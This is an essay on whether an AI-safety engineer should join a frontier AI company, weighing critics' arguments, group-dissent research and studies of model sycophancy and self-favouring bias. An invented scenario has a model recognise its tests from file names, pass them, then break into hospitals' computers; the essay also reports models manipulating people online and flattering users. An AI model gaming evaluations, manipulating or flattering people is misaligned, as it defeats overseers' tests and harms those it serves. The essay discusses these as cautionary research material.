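Someone's time at a company can also become useful after they leave. In *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post, helped by company heads who called for a slowdown. Coxon could describe what executives and senior researchers privately feared because he had worked with them. But he had also spent three years helping to make AI more powerful, and nobody knows whether the attention made up for that.

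These statements can suggest causes of a bad outcome that the engineer might not have thought of, but counting them won't show whether joining usually works out. People who resign in protest have a reason to write publicly, while someone who quietly makes a model safer usually doesn't. On the other hand, some people who regret joining may keep quiet to protect their shares, which OpenAI could take back from its critics under the exit agreements it used until 2024. Altman said he hadn't known about this provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it, but employees could still have kept quiet for fear of losing their shares.

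### How declining the offer turned out badly

People rarely announce that they turned down a job, let alone that they regret it, so the following story is invented. But it starts from conditions that already exist.

It is December 2028. Two years ago the engineer turned down the company's offer and joined the nonprofit, and her closest friends told her she had done the right thing. During 2027 the company stopped releasing its strongest models and kept them for its own research. The nonprofit had no agreement that covered unreleased models, so it went on testing the weaker ones that anyone could buy, and its careful reports made little difference.

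The company gave her job to the runner-up, a good programmer who had never wondered whether a model could recognise a test. In the autumn of 2028, an internal model that had passed all his tests used stolen passwords to break into a hospital group's computers, and the hospitals had to turn ambulances away for two days. The engineer learned from the company's explanation that the model had recognised the tests from a pattern in their file names. She had fixed the same fault in the nonprofit's tests in her first spring there.

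She had made mistakes of her own. Before choosing the nonprofit, she never asked which models it could test. She also turned the company down without asking for the terms that would have made the job acceptable. In 2027 the runner-up wrote to ask how she designed her tests. She didn't answer, because she had told everyone that she wouldn't help the company.

The nonprofit's loss of access is the least certain step. Mills reported that people at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. But Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI brought in METR after the Hugging Face attack. If the nonprofit had similar access, the engineer might have tested the dangerous model herself and been freer than an employee to publish what she found. She can ask the nonprofit about its access before her two weeks are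 up.

Her unanswered letter is a different kind of mistake, because she could have replied without taking the job. If a reply would have prevented the break-in, she could avoid the failure by declining the offer more generously. The story counts against declining itself only if the runner-up would have ignored her advice, or if she could have found the fault only by working with the company's own models. She should check the stories about joining in the same way. In story B, she could have taken the job and refused to approve the summary.

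She also needs two stories about declining, to match her three about joining. In one, she stays in her present job because both offers seem risky, and by 2028 she still works there and has helped nobody. In the other, the nonprofit has all the access it wants, but companies quote its favourable findings in their launch announcements and ignore the rest. She also publishes her testing methods so that anyone can check them, and the training teams at three companies use them to improve their models.

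## Inviting critics to argue against joining

The engineer's failure stories about joining all came from her own imagination. In story A, a training team asks to use her testing systems and she agrees. Someone who has run such systems at a frontier company might tell her something she couldn't have known: the training teams there can see every test from the first day, so nobody would ask.

There are also stories she could think of but would rather not. A friend may suspect that she wants the job mainly because she is tired of earning less than the people she studied with. She is unlikely to write that down herself, but her friend doesn't share her reluctance.

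### Where red teams come from

Armies adopted organised opposition early. In Cold War exercises, American officers called their own side blue and the Soviet side red, and a good red team tried to win the way Soviet commanders would. Intelligence services applied the idea to their own reports. After Israeli military intelligence failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973, it set up a small department to argue against prevailing assessments. The CIA created its Red Cell just after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to give officials analyses that differed from the usual view.

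The devil's advocate is much older. According to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the Catholic Church began investigating everything negative about candidates for sainthood in 1587, and had a devil's advocate argue against them. It abolished the traditional position in 1983, but when it considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. Hitchens believed what he was saying, and psychologists have since tested whether a critic's sincerity makes a difference.

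### Assigned critics and sincere ones

In a 1986 laboratory experiment, management researchers David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan tested whether organised opposition helps groups make decisions about business strategy. Some groups used devil's advocacy, in which some members criticise the others' plan. Others used dialectical inquiry, in which the critics also have to build a rival plan on opposite assumptions. The rest talked until they agreed. Both forms of opposition produced better recommendations than consensus did, but the consensus groups were more satisfied and keener to keep working together, which suggests that feeling good about a decision is a poor sign of its quality.

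Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using either kind of conflict produced significantly better recommendations than their members averaged individually. This suggests that arguing helped the groups use what each person knew.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). But devil's advocacy was often compared with a weak alternative, which Valacich and Schwenk describe in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* as an expert-based approach without conflict. The engineer would be in much the same position if she heard only from the company's recruiter, so almost any opposition might be an improvement.

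The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that assigned dissent could replace sincere dissent. In her first experiment, which she describes in the Spirituality & Health article, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and used computers to discuss compensation for an injury. All four favoured a low sum, but the messages they saw from each other were prewritten. In some groups nobody appeared to disagree, in others one person appeared to sincerely want a high sum, and in the rest that person argued for a high sum after the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

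Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who faced the sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and gave balanced attention to both sides. Those who faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts in favour of the position they already held.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a more believable devil's advocate would do better. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed the same script in every condition. In the three devil's advocate conditions, the group either didn't know what the advocate really thought, knew she disagreed with her own arguments, or knew she believed them. None of these conditions had a significant effect on the number or quality of the solutions participants suggested afterwards. Only people who had faced a sincere dissenter came up with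 more solutions, and more creative ones.

The third version poses a problem for anyone who plans to invite critics. The advocate believed what she argued and the group knew it, but her arguments lost their effect because the experimenter had asked her to make them. Nemeth suspects that people engage less with someone who is playing a role because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

Her experiments have limits. She writes that she had voiced doubts about devil's advocates for years before the first one, so she had a stake in the result. She measured thoughts and solutions, which may not lead to better decisions, and her participants communicated only by typed message.

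A separate team in Germany reached a similar conclusion in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002). They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members privately preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement was better than devil's advocacy at preventing groups from mostly seeking information that supported their favourite option, apparently in part because it affected how confident people were. Each of the four conditions had only about 17 groups.

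Later work mostly supports sincere dissent. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) studied 135 groups of three choosing among four job candidates and concluded that groups decided better when their members disagreed beforehand. The review *Better Than Individuals?* (O'Connor and Nemeth, 2019) argues that dissent stimulates thinking even when the dissenter is wrong, but that role-played dissent is less effective. Collins's *Improving deliberation* calls the research on devil's advocates mixed.

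Contrary arguments therefore seem to help somewhat even when someone is assigned to make them, and they probably help more when the speaker believes them. If the engineer can ask either a friend who thinks she shouldn't take the job or one who thinks she should but agrees to argue against it, she should ask the first.

### Choosing the critics and wording the request

The easiest critic to find is the friend who gives joining only a 20 percent chance of doing more good than harm, because he would object even if she didn't ask him. He knows her well but has never worked at an AI company, so she also needs someone who has, ideally someone who built similar systems there and left because of how the company used them. Two or three critics are enough for a decision she has two weeks to make.

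Choosing sincere opponents has better evidence behind it than any other step in this procedure, but the engineer could spoil the benefit by asking them to play a role, as in "please be my devil's advocate". She could instead write, "I think you believe I shouldn't take this job. Tell me why, and tell me what would change your mind." Nobody has tested whether this wording avoids the problem Nemeth and colleagues found, but it does leave her critics free to say they have changed their minds, which a devil's advocate can't do.

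She should send each critic the same two pages, covering what she would build, who would use it, what good she expects it to do, her other two options and her 90 percent estimate. She should leave out any terms of the offer she has agreed to keep private. She should hold back her failure stories until the critics have replied, because people who read them first will tend to comment on them instead of writing their own.

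If the engineer can't find a sincere opponent in time, she could try a substitute that Nemeth suggests in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. It involves spending several days writing pages on why a decision is wrong and then answering questions about them. Nemeth thinks this is about as close to real dissent as a person can get without a dissenter, but it would take up a good part of the engineer's two weeks.

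### Handling the objections

The critics should write their objections separately, before they talk to the engineer or to each other. Working apart keeps one critic's mistakes from influencing the others, as it does for the people guessing at Kahneman's jar of coins. They should write because in conversation the engineer would start replying after the first sentence, and a friend who saw her face fall might drop his second point.

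Before answering an objection, she restates it until the critic agrees that she has understood it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends a similar rule, which he credits to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Suppose her friend writes, "Your tests will help them launch sooner." She restates this as a worry that the company will use her results for publicity. He says he meant that slow testing now delays each launch by a week or two, which gives outsiders time to react, and that her work would remove the delay. She had replaced his objection with one she already knew how to answer. Restating is a sensible precaution against this, but it lacks the kind of experimental support that sincere dissent has.

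She can then answer the objection with a fact or an argument, change her plan so that the objection no longer applies, or concede it. She should label each response as an answer, a change or a concession, because a promise to "keep an eye on" something is easy to mistake for an answer.

Finally, she asks someone else to judge which of the objections and her responses hold, because she has a motive to find her own answers convincing and each critic has a motive to find them weak. The judge should know enough about software to follow the argument and should gain nothing from either choice, which rules out the recruiter and the manager at the nonprofit who would like to hire her.

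| Objection | Her response | The judge's view |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit needs her more than the company does | Answer: the nonprofit says it has another candidate it likes as much | Holds |
| The training teams will use her tests from the first day | Change: she will join only if her own group controls access, in writing | Holds if the company agrees before she signs |
| Faster tests remove a delay that gives outsiders time to react | Concession: she has no answer | The objection stands |

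She shouldn't decide by counting the rows, because the objection she conceded could matter more than the other two together, or the delay could be so short that losing it does little harm. The judge can tell her whether an answer is sound, but she has to decide how much the objection matters.

### An advocate for joining

If the engineer consults only people who oppose the job, she will hear a one-sided case, just as she would if she spoke only to the recruiter. She therefore also needs an equally serious advocate for joining who follows the same procedure. The advocate should sincerely think she ought to take the job. One candidate is a safety researcher who chose to work at a frontier company and would do so again. A researcher at a company other than the one recruiting her would have less to gain from her answer. The advocate should also write objections to her taking the nonprofit's job,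 and she should restate and answer those too.

Experiments on debates between AI systems give some support for hearing two sides. Researchers study such debates as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than the people do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic was true. Some then read a debate in which two copies of a language model each defended one of the statements. Others questioned a single model that defended one statement, which was false in half of the sessions the researchers set up.

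Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read the debate. Among those who heard one advocate, it did not change significantly (51.3 to 48.8 percent). The first group had more room to improve, since it started worse than a coin toss, but it also ended about nine percentage points ahead.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar comparison with claims about COVID-19. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence in their wrong answers rose by 20.0 percent with a single adviser and by 9.9 percent with a debate.

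Participants in both experiments judged claims that researchers could mark as true or false, which isn't possible with the engineer's decision. Still, she has a similar problem when she listens to one persuasive person on a subject she knows little about. The results also indirectly support having an outside judge read both sides.

Her friend who opposes joining also needs a critic if a company ever makes him an offer. He already has plenty of arguments against joining, so his most useful critic would be someone who sincerely thinks he should accept.

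### How the exercise can go wrong

Critics can be as biased as recruiters. Someone who left a frontier company may need to believe that leaving was right, and someone who runs a nonprofit may be hoping to hire. A hostile review can also replace one error with the opposite one. In a well-known red-team exercise in 1976, the CIA let outside experts, later called Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet strength. The organisers chose people who already thought the agency underestimated the threat, and the team's report overstated several Soviet capabilities.

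A critic's motive doesn't make an argument wrong, though. The engineer can ask each critic, and the advocate for joining, to say what they would gain from her decision and to separate claims she can check from predictions. She can ask other people about a claim like "The company reassigned my whole group after eight months," but she can't check a prediction like "They will betray you" that way.

She might also choose an opponent she expects to beat. A cousin who thinks all computers are evil opposes the job sincerely but is unlikely to challenge her reasoning much. This could be worse than having no critic. In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire found that people who had read weak attacks on a belief, together with replies to them, became harder to persuade when they met a stronger attack, an effect he compared to vaccination. To guard against this, she could ask every critic, "Who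 would make this case better than you?" and then write to the person they name. She could also ask the judge whether any obvious objection is missing.

Even a good critic can leave her more committed, because each answer she writes is another argument for joining in her own words. In Nemeth's first experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate came up with more support for their own view, which gives her some reason to worry. The judge is a partial safeguard. Before she opens the replies, she can also write down how strong she expects the objections to be. If they turn out weaker, she has some reason to become more confident. If they are about as strong as she expected and her estimate still rises from 90 to 95 percent, the rise probably comes from writing her answers rather than from the evidence.

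The same thing can happen to someone who leans towards refusing. He may start with only a mild preference and, after a week of rebutting a friend's case for the job, come to think of refusal as a matter of principle.

### Language models as critics

A language model is an appealing critic because it is available at any time and using it doesn't risk a friendship. But a model told to object is playing devil's advocate, and researchers have tested such models mostly in groups, with mixed results.

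Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, had 350 people in 120 groups predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group saw a prediction from an AI program that the researchers had deliberately trained on biased data. In some groups a language model argued against the program's prediction, and in others it argued against the majority's opinion. It either posted three criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

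Groups became significantly more accurate only when the model replied throughout and argued against the program. Arguing against the majority, which is closer to what the engineer would want, had no significant effect. But those two conditions had only 23 and 17 groups, and the model was GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current ones. People in the most accurate condition also rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so the engineer shouldn't drop a critic just because the exchange leaves her feeling less competent.

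*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a newer experiment, in which 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and the group had to combine it to find the right answer. All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6 percent of groups without a model and 56.5 percent of groups with one. But besides playing devil's advocate, the model summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members. The researchers didn't test these functions separately, so it's unclear how much the devil's advocacy contributed. Help with sharing information will also be less useful to someone deciding alone.

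In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students, each working alone, to improve a website on which residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, some students reviewed their own work, some followed written prompts about conflicts between the people affected, and some received objections from an AI model that spoke for those people. The last two groups reconsidered more and made more improvements than the first. The model raised more conflicting perspectives than the written prompts did, and students who used it came up with and discarded more ideas.

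The engineer could borrow this method by asking a model for the objections of particular people, such as an outside evaluator, the head of a training team, or the manager of a hospital whose computers a badly tested model might attack. She can also list the objections and work through them herself.

She shouldn't use a model to soften or pass on her friends' objections, though. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 96 people in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". When a model wrote its own counterarguments, the atmosphere improved and people were more satisfied. When juniors could also privately send the model their disagreement for it to reword and post as its own, they took part more but felt less safe speaking up and were less satisfied. Her friends are her equals, so the effect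 might be weaker, but she would still lose the sincerity she chose them for.

### Getting a model to disagree

The experiment closest to the engineer's situation was a randomised trial in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their career plans, either with OpenAI's GPT-4o or by answering similar questions in a written survey. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations from the trial. In the larger of the trial's two studies, the researchers had told the model to ask gently challenging questions and not to validate everything automatically, but it challenged people in only 1.2 percent of its turns and praised or reassured them in 51.7 percent. More than half of the participants were never challenged.

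They also ended the study slightly less committed to their plans, and more doubtful, than people who had used the survey. The more often the model asked someone to settle on a choice, the more doubtful that person was at the end. The praise showed no such link. Nepal and colleagues didn't assign these requests at random, so people who were already doubtful may have received more of them. The result is still a reason for the engineer to ask a model for objections rather than for help making up her mind.

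The same model was much better at following instructions that anyone could check. For example, 72 percent of its replies kept to a two-sentence limit. "List six reasons not to take this job that don't appear in my two pages" is therefore a better instruction than "Be tough on me", because she can count the reasons and see whether they are new.

Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is more reassuring. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning before some of them consulted a model. The model offered 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together if they had talked to the model than if they hadn't. Most of the experts surveyed had predicted the reverse. Users apparently made allowances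 for the flattery and still learned from the model.

When the researchers told the model to be even more agreeable, opinions converged less. The engineer can reduce the problem by describing her choice in two separate conversations, saying she leans towards joining in one and towards the nonprofit in the other. Arguments that appear in only one conversation show her what the model leaves out when it agrees with her.

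### When the prospective employer made the model

Asking a company's own model whether to work for that company creates an unusual conflict of interest. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured how favourably models responded to news controversies about their own makers compared with those about other companies. On its scale, 1 means a model is always favourable to its own company and never to others, and −1 means the opposite. Models from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, scored 0.15. A bias of that size could make a model's objections sound milder than they should, though it wouldn't make the model refuse to criticise its maker.

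The bias doesn't always favour the maker. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely language models were to lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035, and varied the company named in the question. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2 percent higher when the question named Anthropic rather than another company. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9 percent lower when it named Google. A forecast about technology isn't career advice, but the engineer can't assume she knows which way to correct for a model's bias.

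She can test for them by giving a model her two pages in three separate conversations, once with the company's real name, once with a competitor's name and once with "Company X", and comparing the objections. If an objection disappears when she uses the real name, she should take it seriously. She will have to remove other details that identify the company, and she should repeat each version a few times because some differences will be due to chance.

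A model from another developer avoids this conflict and spares her from typing her doubts about an employer into that employer's product, though a competitor's model might be too harsh. But switching developers won't help her detect a bias they all share. Every frontier company needs engineers to believe that working on frontier AI can be right, and if that belief has affected all their models, the three versions of her question will get the same gentle answers. Her friend's letter is a better check for this shared bias.

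## The public arguments against joining and Joe Carlsmith's answers

Joe Rogero wrote *So You Want To Work At A Frontier AI Lab* (2025) because promising software engineers kept asking him whether they should work at one, and his answer is always no. He thinks frontier companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman machines closer, and that none of them is on track to make those machines safe. As a strong default, he expects helping with this research to be "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make".

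Rogero makes no exception for safety teams. He argues that most of the safety work at these companies helps or excuses the building of larger models and leaves the hard problems unsolved. In one of his examples, which is close to the engineer's story A, developers can use tests for dangerous abilities as targets and sell the improved performance. He doesn't expect a company to force a safety researcher into capabilities work.

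He then answers the usual reasons for joining. Frontier companies offer better models and more computing power, and he credits them with landmark research, but he expects that if a discovery can also advance capabilities, they will use it to do so. He doubts that a newcomer could change a company's direction. She would have to win an influential position without adopting the company's outlook, push against its financial interests, and survive the backlash. He thinks safety-minded people at OpenAI already tried this and lost. As for gaining experience, he says anyone good enough to get the job can probably do good research elsewhere.

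Rogero has some sympathy for people who want to be inside so that they can raise the alarm, but he expects companies to show their most sensitive information only to senior staff. An employee can usually blow the whistle only once, so she may wait too long for the right moment. The danger may also build up without any single event that outsiders would recognise as proof. Coxon's resignation is some evidence against this last point. He mostly described what people in the industry believed, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his post had more than 115 million views. It is too early to say whether the attention will change what the companies do.

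### Corruption and silence

In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (April 2025), Holly Elmore told employees of frontier companies to "wake up and quit". Elmore runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. In 2016 she favoured putting safety-minded people into OpenAI, when the companies were small enough for a few employees to shape their culture. She thinks employees lost that influence around the release of ChatGPT, when the companies had a valuable product and were openly racing. She now expects a company of a thousand people to change a new employee rather than the reverse.

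In her replies to readers, Elmore said the worst harm was that these jobs keep people from speaking publicly about the danger. Some have signed confidentiality agreements, while others hope to be hired one day or don't want to contradict their friends. On this view, the company could already be influencing the engineer, because she wants to keep her offer.

One reader objected that Elmore used forceful language to push people towards a conclusion without much evidence, and that her claim about inevitable corruption didn't match what he had seen. He added that working at a frontier company can give people expertise and a reputation that make their warnings more credible. Another reader, who took no side on whether anyone should work at these companies, drew from the post the point that almost everyone believes they influence others more than others influence them. Yet within any group, the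 total influence people exert on each other must equal the total they receive. At least some of the people who join a company to change it must therefore be wrong about whether they will influence it more than it influences them.

### Where a solution would come from

In the comments under Rogero's post, one reader argued that if frontier companies have even a 20 percent chance of building a safe superintelligence (an AI far smarter than any human), an employee who raised it to 20.01 percent would have done something heroic. Another replied that she might also speed the company up and leave outside researchers less time. He supposed that nonprofits would have an 80 percent chance of success given enough time, in which case she would do net harm if she lowered their chance by more than 0.0025 percentage points.

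His figure is correct if success by either group is enough and their chances are independent. The 0.01 points she adds to the companies' chance matter only when the nonprofits fail, which happens 20 percent of the time, so they raise the overall chance of success by 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 points. The 0.0025 points she takes from the nonprofits matter only when the companies fail, which happens 80 percent of the time, so they lower the overall chance by the same amount, 0.0025 × 0.8 = 0.002 points. If the nonprofits had started with only a 20 percent chance, she could lower their chance by four times as much, 0.01 points, before she did net harm.

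Nobody can measure effects this small, but the engineer can ask herself where she expects a solution to come from, and whether she would still agree with Rogero if she expected it to come from somewhere else. The first reader complained that advice like Rogero's is presented as common sense for anyone worried about AI, when it depends on the controversial belief that companies will fail where nonprofits could succeed.

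### If someone else would do the job anyway

Rogero and 80,000 Hours both reject the argument that the engineer might as well take the job because somebody else will if they don't. Rogero says he wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on his "not being too good" at his job. 80,000 Hours says that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent, in which case another good engineer increases the total work they get done. It also says that replacement is usually too hard to model to count for much, and that common-sense morality gives people a strong reason not to do harmful work even if it would happen without them.

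Elmore seems to disagree about how much individuals matter. When a reader asked what would happen if safety-minded employees left together, she said almost nothing would change at the companies. Another reader asked why the companies paid such high salaries to people who weren't helping. Someone else replied that an employee can help a company make money without making it any safer.

The engineer could therefore be hard to replace as a builder of fast testing systems but easy to replace as an influence on the company, which would be the worst combination. The opposite is also possible, if the runner-up would build equally fast systems but never notice that a model could recognise a test. The engineer should compare herself with the runner-up separately on each part of the job.

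### What informed people disagreed about

80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take roles that also advance capabilities. Eleven replied, and Hilton (2023) published their answers in full in *Anonymous advice*. He didn't count the answers for and against, and a count would mean little because half the people didn't reply and 80,000 Hours had chosen people for their range of views. The answers are more useful for showing why informed people disagree.

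One opponent thought the main effect of capabilities work was to hasten the destruction of everything. The opponent asked readers to suppose that humanity will survive for five years after inventing artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and that a safety problem takes ten years to solve with AGI or twenty without it. Researchers could then do only half the work after AGI and would need ten years beforehand to do the rest, so anything that brings AGI closer takes away time they can't make up afterward.

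The adviser who compared one researcher with the 6,000 authors at a conference reached the opposite conclusion, partly because they didn't think shorter timelines reduced safety much at that stage. This adviser expected people who built careers in mainstream AI research to be better placed to influence companies when it mattered. Another thought the effect of one engineer was usually small and easy to outweigh. A third suggested judging such jobs by whether they help the leading companies trust each other. By that standard, a 1 percent reduction in one company's estimate of the chance that a rival would betray it would justify the job, but a 0.1 percent reduction might not.

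These answers are more than three years old, and their age affects both sides of the argument. Benton thinks AI agents smarter than any living human may exist within a couple of years. If he is right, a month of acceleration now uses up a larger share of the remaining time than it did in 2023. Someone who joined in 2023 to become influential may have done so by now, but the engineer would only be starting.

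Even advisers who were open to capabilities roles warned that such jobs change people's views. One had noticed that people at AI companies tend to believe, or come to believe, that making AI safe will be fairly easy, and suspected that this was largely due to motivated reasoning and conformity. The warning is more persuasive because this adviser had no general objection to joining. The same adviser was most enthusiastic about safety researchers who spend some time inside AI companies and some outside.

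### Why Carlsmith joined

Carlsmith published his answers to objections like these on 3 November 2025. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, where he studied the risks of advanced AI and eventually led a research team. At Anthropic he would help write the document that describes how its AI model, Claude, should think and behave. He thought this might be his best way to help the world through the arrival of advanced AI, but he wasn't confident. He also expected to learn a lot by seeing a frontier company up close.

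Carlsmith began with an objection to the work itself, that most of the danger may come from AIs that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He gave this some weight, but thought that an AI could also cause a catastrophe while obeying badly written instructions. He also thought the content of the instructions might affect how well a model follows them, and could matter for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

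### His answers to six objections

The first general objection was that Anthropic makes the world worse and that people shouldn't work for such a company. Carlsmith tentatively thought it did more good than harm, because it was unusually likely to do things like share evidence of danger or support sensible regulation. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He recognised that this comparison was flawed, because Anthropic's employees would otherwise be doing something else, perhaps something better. He was also wary of counting on the company to do the right thing if that would cripple it commercially. He was less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic was good on balance, but he didn't think his decision depended on it. He knew people who seemed to be doing good at worse institutions, and he had the same impression of some of Anthropic's safety researchers,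 including Hubinger.

Other critics want safety-minded people to concentrate on slowing or stopping AI development from outside the companies, which have strong reasons to resist. Carlsmith agreed that restraint was extremely important, but he thought people also needed to learn how to make AI safe, since most proposals for a slowdown are meant to buy time for that work. He also thought employees could sometimes promote restraint from inside, for example by helping a company demonstrate a danger credibly. He left open how to divide effort between restraint and safety work.

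Carlsmith mostly conceded the third objection, that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety. Concentrating them in one place could encourage groupthink and make them reluctant to criticise the company. He thought his particular job was better done at Anthropic than elsewhere, and accepted that he would add to the problem.

Carlsmith writes publicly about AI, so limits on his speech were a more personal worry, and he changed his plan in response. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that he would need approval only for writing about his work there. He could publish anything else as long as he made clear that he spoke for himself, though he would keep the communications staff informally updated. He still expected some friction from social pressure, confidential information and lack of time. If he couldn't do roughly the amount and type of public writing he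 wanted, he would see that as "a strong reason to leave".

The job might also distort Carlsmith's opinions. He had published many of his main views before joining, so he and others could compare them with what he said later, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with his colleagues. He wouldn't promise never to move closer to his colleagues' views, because they might be right. However, his earlier views are not a fully independent starting point for that comparison, because Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the organisation Carlsmith was leaving, is married to Anthropic's president, according to a disclosure by 80,000 Hours.

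Finally, people might take his decision as an endorsement of Anthropic. Carlsmith admitted that it was partly one, since he felt better about working there than at some competitors. He wrote the post to explain the extent of that endorsement. He was substantially more worried than the typical Anthropic employee about AI escaping human control, and thought he might favour stronger regulation than the company did.

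### Joining despite a double-digit risk

Carlsmith thought the technology had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic itself might play an important part in that. He believed neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could, and summed it up as getting lucky or getting AI to solve the problem. He thought the benefits of superintelligence didn't justify the present risk, so the only viable reason to try building it was that somebody else would anyway. He wrote that a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't allow any company to proceed.

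Rogero and Elmore could agree with nearly all of this. They disagree with Carlsmith about what one person should do when the world isn't stopping the companies. He thought it didn't follow that Anthropic should shut down alone, or that nobody worried about AI should work there. The engineer therefore needs evidence about whether the company gives up money or speed for safety when it matters, and whether someone in her role has ever helped make that happen. Evidence about how dangerous AI is won't settle the argument for her.

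### What readers asked him

Carlsmith wrote that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race. Some readers asked what conditions would make that the right decision, and his post doesn't name any. One reader quoted an earlier interview in which Karnofsky, speaking for himself, had refused to set a threshold in advance. Karnofsky thought the decision would depend on the safeguards, on signs that an AI meant harm and, in uncertain cases, on what a pause would achieve. That may be realistic, but it gives employees nothing specific to hold the company to.

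Another reader asked why Carlsmith hadn't signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Several employees of frontier companies had signed. He said he had hesitated over the public support condition because he wanted to work out what kind of support to require, and that he might still sign.

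The sharpest exchange was about Carlsmith's Anthropic shares. A reader argued that someone who helps shape Claude shouldn't stand to lose huge sums if he concludes that it is unsafe to continue. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the shares would do much to remove it. But he also cared about what the money could do through donations and for his own freedom and family. He planned to accept the shares for now and reconsider once he knew the job better. An Anthropic employee wrote that he never noticed his own shares affecting his decisions, and someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Coxon later told Axios that he had resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

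### What has happened since

Carlsmith got the work he joined to do. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it described as crucial to how it trains Claude. Carlsmith was one of the two lead authors. Benton wrote in September that Anthropic's models had manipulated people on the internet. Presumably they weren't following the constitution when they did this, so the incidents fit the objection that the main danger is disobedience. But it's hard to tell how much good the constitution has done, because nobody knows how the models would have behaved with a worse one, or with one that Askell had written without Carlsmith.

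Carlsmith has also continued to publish views that would be inconvenient for an AI company. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argued that it would be reasonable to ban dangerous AI development unless a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards. He said this was vastly more than companies currently have to do. But he rejected the view that people worried about AI should work on almost nothing except restraint. In a March 2026 talk at Yale Law School, he again spoke only for himself. These are good signs about his freedom to write, though outsiders can't see what he decided not to publish.

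In the same essay, he examined the claim that countries must race because their rivals will. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Your country has a reason to rush if its rival is rushing, but otherwise rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, which could easily outweigh any advantage from winning. Two countries that each expect the other to rush may therefore create a race that neither wanted. One engineer can't change these expectations much by declining a job, but the example gives her reason to be suspicious of colleagues who treat the race as inevitable.

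Elmore responded to Carlsmith's announcement with one word, "Sellout". Mordechai Rorvig, who interviewed her for *The moral critic of the AI industry*, had until then felt that Carlsmith deserved at least some understanding. Elmore says her comment affected how Rorvig thought about Carlsmith's decision. She has since argued for naming people who join OpenAI and Anthropic, on the podcast episode *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. Public shaming may discourage the next person from joining. But it doesn't answer any of Carlsmith's arguments, and fear of it distorts a person's thinking about whether to join, much as a high salary does.

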